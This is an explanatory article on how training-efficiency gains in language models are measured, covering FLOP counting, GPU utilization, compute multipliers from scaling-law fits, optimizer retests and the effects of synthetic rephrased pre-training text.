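# Measuring training-efficiency gains from synthetic data, simulated environments and new AI chips

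## What training efficiency means

Training efficiency is how much ability an AI model gains for the resources spent on training it. The resource can be arithmetic, time, money or electricity. Developers improve what a model learns from by having other models write or rewrite training text and by building simulated tasks for the model to practise on. These improvements let the model reach a given ability with less arithmetic. Developers also buy faster chips, which do the same arithmetic sooner or for less money. Developers and vendors usually report either kind of gain as a single ratio, which means little unless the reader knows which resource it refers to.

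### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. It processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training is the process of adjusting them.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes billions or trillions of tokens, traditionally from the web. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. After pre-training, the model has absorbed a great deal of information but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. In the later stages, called post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or an agent, for instance by training it further on examples of good answers.

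Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training that doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program. A rule scores the attempt, for example by running the program's tests, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. The task, the simulated setting in which the model acts and the scoring rule together form an environment, and one complete attempt is a rollout. According to Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), companies mainly scaled up pre-training from 2020 to 2023, then in 2024 began to scale up reinforcement learning as a second stage, which teaches models to reason in steps. Models that reason this way also use more computation for each answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits significant recent gains to that extra computation. Training efficiency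 excludes it because it occurs when the model is used, not when it is trained.

Comparing two training runs requires a measure of how good the resulting models are. The most basic measure is loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text it has not seen. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39; at one half, the loss is about 0.69. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, datasets and training budgets grow, which makes it convenient for comparing runs. But users care about what a model can do, and benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model answers correctly, is a closer measure of that. Loss and benchmark accuracy may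 not improve together. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that a model's loss improves continuously, while a practical skill such as solving coding problems may appear abruptly.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s).

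For most language models a short rule gives the total. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter ought to change and costs about twice as much, or 4N. Kaplan and colleagues added the two to get 6N operations per token. For D training tokens,

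training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

A model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 180 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (180 × 10⁹), or about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the rule's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent. The gap is similar for the Swiss model Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10²⁴.

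Counting the wrong parameters causes much larger errors. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so the formula should include only the parameters active for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) therefore gives the model's training compute as 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate this figure about thirtyfold.

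Reinforcement learning raises the factor of 6 because the model has to generate the tokens before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N operations to generate each rollout token and 6N to train on it, for a total of 8N. Methods that also check each token against a reference copy of the model add another 2N.

### From operations to hours

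A FLOP count contains no information about time. Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and the usual unit of machine time is the GPU-hour, one GPU used for one hour. To get from FLOP to GPU-hours one needs the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that peak that the training run achieves. The standard measure of the fraction is model FLOP utilization, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as

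MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP required per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s.

MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model itself requires. To save memory, training programs often throw away intermediate results and calculate them again later. This repeated work keeps the chip busy but does not count towards MFU. Most of the remaining gap between MFU and 100% comes from time the chip spends waiting for data from memory, for other chips, or for an earlier step to finish.

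Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 on that chip, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses that figure for its conversions. At 40 percent MFU, the example's 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP take about 6,070 GPU-hours, or just under four days on 64 GPUs.

Utilization varies from run to run, usually between 20 and 60 percent according to Erben and colleagues. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts it at 30 to 50 percent for large runs in its method notes, *Estimation*. Utilization can be low even on new hardware. For Nvidia's recent B300 chips, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent during steady pre-training and 18 percent when the average includes the slow warm-up after restarts.

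This spread matters to anyone who estimates a model's compute from outside. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) considers a model whose developer disclosed only 370,000 H100-hours, and estimates its compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 50 percent utilization. At 21 percent utilization, the estimate would be 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

MFU also depends on which peak speed is used as the denominator. Recent chips run faster with fewer bits per number, so each number format has its own peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures training in a 4-bit format but divides by the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's GB200, 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. The result is a reasonable way to compare useful throughput, but it is higher than the share of the chip's 4-bit capacity in use.

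### Needing fewer operations and paying less for each

Pilz and colleagues separate the two kinds of gain with a simple model. A developer invests a sum of money i, which buys a budget of operations, b = f_h(i), that depends on the price and speed of hardware. The training method then turns that budget into performance, p = f_a(b). Better chips improve f_h, while better algorithms, data and environments improve f_a. Because performance depends on both functions, p = f_a(f_h(i)), either kind of progress makes models cheaper, and the two are easy to confuse.

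The compute multiplier describes only the second function. It is the compute a baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same target. The example run of 8 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens was the baseline in such a comparison. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained that model on RedPajama, a lightly filtered collection of web text, and used its average accuracy on 14 benchmarks, about 57 percent, as the target. In the company's *BeyondWeb* (2025), a model of the same size reached that accuracy after 23.2 billion tokens of a dataset that includes text rewritten by another model. By the 6ND rule, the compute falls from 8.6 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, a multiplier of about 7.8 (the company rounds it down to 7.7).

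Suppose the developer also replaces Nvidia's older A100 chips with H100s. The A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) assumes 400 watts per A100 and 700 per H100. In this example, both chips reach 40 percent MFU, an A100-hour costs €2 and an H100-hour costs €3. The prices are illustrative, and the energy figures cover only the GPUs.

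| Resource | A100, RedPajama | H100, RedPajama | H100, BeyondWeb | Gain from chip | Gain from data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (FLOP) | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| GPU-hours | 19,200 | 6,070 | 780 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 25 |
| Rental cost | €38,500 | €18,200 | €2,350 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 16 |
| Energy (billion joules) | 27.7 | 15.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 14 |

Changing the chip improves efficiency by a factor of 3.2, 2.1 or 1.8, or not at all, depending on the unit. The H100 is about three times as fast, but it costs more per hour and draws more power, and training the model takes the same number of operations. The gain from data is the same in every row because using fewer tokens reduces every measure proportionally. This holds only if the calculation leaves out the resources used to produce the rewritten text.

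The chip's gain is also sensitive to utilization. If the H100s reached 21 percent MFU while the A100s stayed at 40, the advantage in GPU-hours would shrink from a factor of 3.2 to 1.7, and the advantage in euros would shrink to 1.1. At the assumed power ratings, the H100s would use slightly more electricity than the A100s.

Absolute figures for energy and machine time vary still more with what the estimator includes. Epoch AI multiplies the power of an H100 by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other building needs, which together roughly double the figure for the chip alone. The Apertus team recorded about 6 million GPU-hours for its main run, excluding failures and downtime. At the team's assumed 560 watts per chip, that would be 3.4 gigawatt-hours. The team's published estimate is 5 gigawatt-hours because it assumes a realistic schedule of 90 days on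 4,096 GPUs. For the successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives about 2 million GPU-hours for the logged production runs and 9 million for the whole project.

A new chip may slightly change the FLOP count needed to reach a given loss. Part of the speed of new chips comes from number formats with fewer bits, and the lower precision may slow learning slightly, so that a run needs more tokens and therefore more FLOP. The European Commission and Epoch AI both follow the standard practice of counting a low-precision operation the same as any other.

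The term "compute multiplier" also has more than one meaning. Amodei uses it for anything that lowers the dollar cost of a given ability, including new hardware, so a multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of a model from $10 million to $5 million. The advantage of the FLOP definition is that a faster chip has a multiplier of 1 by definition, so you can multiply the gains from chips and methods without double counting.

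*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) defines effective compute as physical training compute times the efficiency gain, which here is the multiplier. With a multiplier of 7.8, the full 180-billion-token run on BeyondWeb data has an effective compute of 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, the same as training on 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama. This figure is an extrapolation, because DatologyAI measured the multiplier at the baseline's score. The full run ended about seven percentage points higher, where the multiplier could be larger or smaller.

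Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another case Ho names where the concept of training efficiency fits poorly. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of its teacher model, BERT, for 3 percent of the compute. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if the compute used to train BERT is left out. Distillation also reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities without providing a way to reach higher ones. Synthetic data from a strong model can raise the same difficulty.

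### Why forecasters care

These ratios affect when a capability becomes affordable, and to how many developers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance as its price falls. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model. The largest spenders also benefit from this, so they tend to reach new capabilities first even as older ones spread. Amodei observes that companies put their savings into smarter models rather than cutting their budgets.

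Budgets vary widely. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that took about 250,000 GPU-hours and 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, at an estimated cost of €500,000. Josh You of Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, though this covers far more than one training run. If methods improve several-fold a year, which Ho thinks is likely although the evidence is very uncertain, much smaller groups could in a few years afford abilities that only the largest companies can afford today. Ho's example is a model good enough to help novices develop biological weapons.

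The ratio a forecaster needs depends on what limits the developer. A university with a fixed allocation of machine time benefits from anything that saves GPU-hours, while a start-up that rents its chips needs to save money. Regulators often use the FLOP count. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Cheaper chips let more developers reach that threshold, while better data and methods let them train an equally capable model without exceeding it.

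## How a speedup is calculated

The simplest way to get a compute multiplier is to divide two token counts, as in the BeyondWeb example. The result is correct for one score and one model size, but it doesn't show whether the ratio would hold for a larger model, how much of it is noise, or how well the developer trained the baseline. A more careful estimate compares two whole curves.

### From training runs to a ratio

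The developer first chooses an existing dataset or method as the baseline and sets a target, which is usually a loss on text that neither model was trained on but is sometimes a benchmark score.

The developer then trains both methods at several budgets, for example 10, 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens. Each budget needs its own complete run, because a reading from the middle of a longer run can put the wrong method ahead. Training programs normally reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of a run, and the loss drops as they do so. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss curves of two methods can cross several times during this phase.

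The next step is to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss, to each method's results. For a model of fixed size a common form is

L(D) = E + B / D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The coefficient B sets the height of the curve above E, and the exponent β sets how quickly the curve falls towards it. If the model's size varies too, the formula gains a similar term for the number of parameters, and the developer must decide how to divide each budget between parameters and tokens. The best division depends on the method. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, compared optimizers, the algorithms that decide how to adjust the parameters after each batch. The best ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter for the usual optimizer and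 7.4 for a newer one called Muon.

The multiplier is the horizontal distance between the two curves. A horizontal line at the target loss meets the new method's curve at some number of tokens, D_new, and the baseline's curve at a larger number, D_base. The multiplier is D_base ÷ D_new. For a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so this is also the ratio of compute. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write the multiplier as a function of the target loss ℓ,

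π(ℓ) = C_A(ℓ) ÷ C_B(ℓ),

where C_A(ℓ) and C_B(ℓ) are the amounts of compute at which the fitted curves of the baseline A and the new method B reach that loss.

### Gains that change with scale

If two methods differ only in B, the multiplier is (B_base ÷ B_new)^(1/β) at every scale, but it changes with scale if they differ in the exponent β.

Suppose that E and B are equal, that D is in billions of tokens, and that the exponent is 0.30 for the baseline and 0.33 for the new method. When the two losses are equal, E and B cancel, leaving D_new^0.33 = D_base^0.30. The multiplier is then

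D_base ÷ D_new = D_base^(1 − 0.30/0.33) = D_base^(1/11).

The table shows this calculation for three budgets. It uses E = 2 and B = 1 for the losses, but any other shared values would give the same multipliers.

| Tokens used by baseline | Baseline loss | Tokens the new method needs | Multiplier | Difference in loss at equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.251 | 66 billion | 1.5 | 0.032 |
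| 1 trillion | 2.126 | 534 billion | 1.9 | 0.024 |
| 10 trillion | 2.063 | 4.3 trillion | 2.3 | 0.015 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these multipliers for the same pair of methods, so a speedup quoted without a scale is incomplete. The curves meet at 1 billion tokens, where a test would find no gain, and below that the new method is worse. The multiplier can grow while the difference in loss (last column) shrinks, because both curves flatten.

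Chen and colleagues measured this kind of gain by comparing a model that adds layers partway through training with a standard transformer, the network design behind current language models. The multiplier was 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 at 10²⁰. On a second dataset, they tested the new method's curve with a run at eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and the loss was slightly better than predicted. The fitted curves give a multiplier of 1.8 at that run's compute, about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 2.7 at 10²⁵. The projection to 10²⁵ is much less certain because it extends almost four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run.

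Gains can also shrink as models get larger. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), some optimizers that perform about equally well on small models lose their advantage over the baseline on larger ones, while others extend it.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design for processing text, is an extreme case. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the multiplier was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives more than 20,000. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so this figure depends almost entirely on the curves staying straight for another six orders of magnitude.

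### Flat curves and noise

Small differences in performance can produce large multipliers. If a baseline's accuracy on a benchmark rises by 2 percentage points each time its training data doubles, a new dataset with a 6-point lead is worth three doublings, or 2³ = 8 times the data. A 1-point error in that lead is worth half a doubling and changes the multiplier by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so the true figure could be about 5.7 or 11.

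The speedup depends as much on the slope as on the lead. The same 6-point lead would count as a 4× speedup if accuracy rose by 3 points per doubling, and as 64× if it rose by only 1 point, as it might near the top of a benchmark.

Loss also falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues note that the exponent relating the two may be as low as 0.05 for language models. Dividing a small percentage change in loss by this exponent gives the approximate percentage change in compute, so a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to about 40 percent in compute.

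Some of the measured difference between two methods is due to chance. Training involves random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, which depend on a number called the seed. *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates the resulting variation as the standard deviation of final scores across runs with different seeds. Repeating a large run costs too much, so the paper proposes using the variation in scores among the last few saved copies of the model from a single run instead. The variation also depends on the training settings. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports five runs of a model with 50 million parameters, in which variation between seeds was up to three times as large at high learning rates or with small batches.

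In the table's example, suppose noise makes the baseline's measured loss 0.005 lower than it should be. The calculated multiplier drops only from 1.52 to 1.43 at 100 billion tokens, but from 2.3 to 1.8 at 10 trillion. Larger models and longer runs tend to give less noisy losses, which partly offsets this effect.

Bootstrapping uses such noise to put an error bar on the multiplier. Suppose each method has five runs with different seeds at every budget. The analyst draws five runs at random from each method's set at each budget, allowing repeats, then refits both curves and recalculates the multiplier. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the error bar.

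Such an interval doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. For example, if the analyst sets E to zero when the true value is higher, resampling won't reveal the error. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports a multiplier of 1.19 for a variant of Muon over a Muon baseline, based on five model sizes, and checks the result by leaving out one size at a time. It cautions that the resulting range measures sensitivity to individual points and doesn't cover uncertainty about the formula.

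### Choices that move the figure

The choice of baseline probably affects a calculated speedup the most. Using roughly 20 times less compute, the largest model that Chen and colleagues trained matches the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, on a suite of benchmarks. Compared with a carefully tuned standard transformer trained on the same data, the speedup at that compute budget is 1.8×. Most of the 20× therefore comes from factors other than the new design, including better data and six years of other improvements. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison with GPT-3 as indicative.

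The metric can change the result even when the baseline stays the same. At benchmark scores equal to those of various GPT-3 models, their fitted curves give multipliers of 2.5 to 3.5 over the standard transformer. Measured by loss at the budget of their largest run, the multiplier is 1.8. Both figures are valid, but a reader who compares a loss-based figure from one paper with a benchmark-based figure from another could mistake a difference in metric for a difference in method.

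A developer can also choose training data that resembles the benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) openly selects web documents to match a set of target benchmarks. On one pool of text, the selected data has a multiplier of 1.8 over a strong existing filter and 4.7 over no filtering. Data selected for a single benchmark often made models worse at others. A multiplier from such data is real for the targeted tasks but may overstate the gain in general ability. It may also overstate that gain when a developer tunes a data recipe against the benchmarks it later reports, even without intending to match them.

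A speedup of "up to 3×" is the best result among several models, tasks or budgets, and the best of many noisy results is probably partly luck. Percentages also cause confusion. With a multiplier of 1.4, the baseline needs 40 percent more compute than the new method, but the new method saves only 29 percent, because 1 ÷ 1.4 is 0.71. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* describes a multiplier of 1.4 as a 40 percent saving.

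### Retesting faster optimizers

Optimizer research is a good test of how much the baseline matters, because many papers have claimed speedups over AdamW, long the standard optimizer. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon and several other recent optimizers use the structure of the matrices in which a network stores its parameters. Published claims for new optimizers mostly range from 1.4 to 2 times the speed of AdamW.

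Wen and colleagues retested ten alternatives. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. For every optimizer they tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. Running this search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so for that size they used formulas fitted to the best settings of the smaller models. To calculate a speedup, they fitted AdamW's loss curve for each model size, used it to calculate how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss, and divided that amount by the data the other optimizer had used.

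They found that the usual AdamW baseline was weak. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of the new optimizers claimed. No alternative was more than 1.4× as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The advantage fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer showed up in benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 over ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98.

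Qiu and colleagues dispute this decline. They tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million parameters, then used theoretical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. With these rules, Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4× in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its advantage at the largest size fell below 1.1×. Poor tuning can therefore make a speedup look smaller or larger than it is.

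This could explain part of the decline in the earlier study, which at 1.2 billion parameters used a full search to check its predicted settings only for AdamW. It probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since the advantage was already shrinking among the smaller models, where every optimizer had its own search. The two studies also used different data and batch sizes. According to *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can change the measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3, which is most of the gap between 1.1 and 1.4.

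A sequel to the retest, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again finds ordinary Muon about 10 percent ahead at 1.2 billion parameters. A version of Muon that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed is 20 to 30 percent ahead, and its lead grows with longer training. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from adjusting the size and the direction of each weight matrix separately. On large mixture-of-experts models, this method reaches AdamW's loss with about half the compute. For ordinary Muon on models of around a billion parameters, a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times is a reasonable range, and the evidence for a twofold gain is poor.

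All of these figures are based on tokens or the model's own arithmetic, so they leave out the extra work that Muon does at each step. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation keeps this below 10 percent. In the small-scale experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), however, Muon took more than half of the training time. Muon did better in every comparison at equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when measured by elapsed time. The result may not carry over to large clusters, which the paper didn't test.

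### How data quality changes the curve

Some earlier work treated better data as though it were simply more data, which would mean replacing D in the scaling law with a larger effective number of tokens. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested how data quality affects the whole formula. From one web crawl they built 23 datasets, 14 by filtering and 9 by having a language model rewrite some or all of the text. They trained over 100 models on each, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted

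L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters. To make the datasets comparable, they measured every model's loss on the same collection of outside texts.

All five fitted terms changed with the data, often in opposing directions. At the start of the filtering sequence, with D in tokens, B was 1,537 and β was 0.23. After two more filters and the removal of exact duplicates, B was 157 and β was 0.16. The lower B reduces the loss, but the lower β means additional data helps less. Across the filtered datasets, B and β had a rank correlation of 0.96. As a result, the loss curves often cross, and the dataset with the lowest loss in small experiments may not have the lowest loss in a large run.

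For a given compute budget, the best number of training tokens per parameter also varied between datasets. At the scale of today's large models, the fitted optima differed by a factor of up to 182. The natural controlled comparison, which uses the same model size and token count for every dataset, can therefore favour one of them.

The ranking also depended on the test text, more so for the filtered datasets than for the rewritten ones. Between collections of test text, the average rank correlations of the fitted coefficients and exponents were 0.32 to 0.46 for the filtered datasets and 0.76 to 0.91 for the rewritten ones. A filter that ranks best on encyclopedia articles may therefore not rank best on legal documents.

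In the study, removing exact duplicates left 83 percent of the text and yielded a 100× gain in compute efficiency, according to the fitted curves. Looser matching, which also removes near-duplicates, raised the figure to 300×. These estimates need more caution because the plotted curves for deduplication extend to 10³⁵ FLOP, while the largest possible run on the filtered data, with 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, would use about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

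The floor E is a particular weakness. In a separate analysis of 299 pairs of training and test sets, the authors found that the standard formula gave an E below 0.1 in 59 percent of cases, which they consider implausible. The curve for exact deduplication has an E of 0.05, against 0.50 for the same data before deduplication. A floor that is too low lets a curve keep falling when it should level off, which inflates the ratio at large scales. The authors also used one peak learning rate for all model sizes, which could distort the exponents.

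The broader finding looks more reliable, because the same general pattern of shifts remained in the paper's refit of the curves, which used a method that keeps E away from zero. It seems safe to conclude that data quality can change the slope of a scaling law, but much less safe to attribute a factor of 100 to any one filter.

### Reading a reported speedup

- Check which resource the figure refers to. A method that saves tokens may save no time.
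- Find out what the baseline was, and whether the developer tuned it as thoroughly as the new method.
- Look for the scale of the largest actual run. Any multiplier for a larger scale is a forecast.
- If the target is a benchmark score, find how many points the baseline gains per doubling of data or compute. An error of that many points changes the multiplier by a factor of 2.
- Ask whether the developer used the test, or something similar to it, to select the training data.
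- See whether the error bar includes runs with different seeds, and whether another reasonable formula would give a similar answer.
- Where the claim says "up to", look for the typical result and the result at the largest scale.

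## Synthetic text in pre-training

Synthetic text is text that a model or program writes for another model to train on. Reported speedups from adding it to pre-training data range from none to 15-fold. Much of that spread comes from differences in baselines and tests, so the studies disagree less than they appear to.

Developers want synthetic text partly because good web text is scarce. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that filtering removes about 90 percent of the original web text from two popular collections, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. DCLM has about 1 trillion distinct tokens left, while some models train on 15 trillion. According to *BeyondWeb*, by 2025 the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all reported using rewritten text heavily or gaining from it.

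### Rewriting pages and writing textbooks

There are two main ways to make such text. In rephrasing, a generator model receives a web page and an instruction, for example to rewrite the page in the style of Wikipedia. The facts come from the page, so the generator doesn't need to know much about the subject. In textbook generation, the generator receives only a topic or an outline and supplies the facts itself. An invented example shows the difference:

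| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page | HOME > TIPS > VEG. Rhubarb crowns £4.99!! Plant Nov to March. dont pick any the 1st yr, lets the roots get strong. Leaves r poisonous btw. 12 comments. SHARE |
| Rephrased as an encyclopedia entry | Gardeners plant rhubarb crowns between November and March. They leave the stalks unpicked in the first year so that the roots grow strong. The leaves are poisonous. |
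| Rephrased as a question and answer | Why should you leave rhubarb unpicked in its first year? It lets the roots grow strong. |
| New textbook chapter | Chapter 4: Perennial vegetables. A perennial plant lives for more than two years. Rhubarb survives the winter by storing energy in thick underground stems. Exercise: name two other perennial vegetables. |

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, introduced WRAP, in which a model with 7 billion parameters rewrote pages from C4, a noisy web collection, in four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, or questions and answers. They kept passages to 300 tokens because the rewriting model tended to lose information from longer ones. They mixed equal amounts of original and rewritten text so that a model trained on the mix would still handle typos and bad grammar.

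Su and colleagues, at Nvidia, applied rephrasing on a much larger scale. Their dataset, Nemotron-CC, has 4.4 trillion tokens of web text and 1.9 trillion of synthetic text. They first sorted web pages by quality, using three classifiers. The generator rewrote the worst pages once, in the Wikipedia style, to remove errors and clutter. It rewrote the best pages in five ways, including varied question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages and lists of facts, to produce more text from the same knowledge. This turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion. The team left pages of middling quality alone for lack of time and computing resources.

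*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, describes the textbook method. The generator first wrote an outline for a ten-chapter book inspired by a web page. It then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, for one of four audiences ranging from schoolchildren to experts. The results could be odd, as with an outline for a textbook on a baseball team's spring training that included a chapter on injury updates. Cosmopedia, an open collection, contains 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a model in a similar way.

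Textbook generation can pass on the generator's factual errors, but rephrasing also introduces mistakes. One web page in Meta's examples advertises a car part with 100 percent more cooling area than the standard part. The rewritten version includes a question about the standard part's cooling area, with the answer that it is 100 percent more than the standard part's.

### Why rewritten text might help

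Researchers have proposed three main reasons why rewritten text makes training more efficient: it contains more information per token, its style is closer to that of the benchmarks, and it is more varied than repeated pages. DatologyAI tested each explanation in *BeyondWeb* by training 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens. In most of these experiments, the baseline model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text and averaged 45.5 percent on 14 benchmarks.

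To test the effect of information density, the company replaced the second pass with other text. The average rose to 46.7 percent with plain summaries of the same pages and to 47.1 percent with Cosmopedia's textbooks. Much of the benefit of textbooks may therefore come from condensing information, which a summary does with less compute.

The style explanation starts from the observation that web text is largely blogs, news and product pages, while benchmarks and user prompts are mostly questions. DatologyAI classified under 4 percent of RedPajama, its lightly filtered web collection, as conversational. Raising that share to 20 percent with natural rather than synthetic conversations improved accuracy from 43.2 to 44.0 percent on tests that included worked examples. Raising it to 50 percent added only 0.1 points.

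To test the effect of variety, DatologyAI compared repeated text with new text. A model trained on 20 billion distinct tokens scored 46.2 percent, 0.7 points more than a model trained on 10 billion distinct tokens, repeated. Using a generator to continue the existing documents also gave 46.2 percent. The company notes that the generator was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added information from its own training data.

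Each individual change added about one point, while rephrasing the same good pages added 3.7 and the full BeyondWeb recipe added 4.9. None of the individual changes accounts for most of the gain, so they probably work together, or the tests missed something.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Hugging Face that produced the FinePhrase dataset, gives stronger evidence that variety helps. The team had several small models turn web pages into mathematical word problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions closely, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters. SmolLM2 produced no digits at all in 23 percent of its outputs and got only 57 percent of its equations right, against 79 percent for Qwen 3. Yet across four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55 on the study's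 benchmarks, against 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's text. SmolLM2's own training included rewriting tasks, which may also have helped.

### What the makers report

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and reported that WRAP sped up pre-training about threefold, measured by accuracy on question-answering tasks. The speedup was 15-fold when measured by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. After 10 billion tokens, the WRAP model predicted text from collections other than C4 better than the C4 model did after 150 billion. On held-out text from C4, the WRAP model did slightly worse than the model trained on C4 alone. The same comparison can therefore yield a multiplier of 15, 3 or less than 1, depending on the test. Maini and colleagues preferred the figure based on tasks, and considered a test on C4 unfair to a model that had also trained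 on other styles.

DatologyAI's headline figure is the 7.7× speedup over RedPajama described earlier, in which training with BeyondWeb for 23.2 billion tokens matched training on RedPajama for 180 billion. The company also compared BeyondWeb with Nemotron-Synth, the part of Nvidia's synthetic text made from high-quality pages. BeyondWeb matched Nemotron-Synth's 180-billion-token result after 66.2 billion tokens, a 2.7× speedup. Each synthetic dataset supplied 40 percent of the training tokens, and RedPajama supplied the rest.

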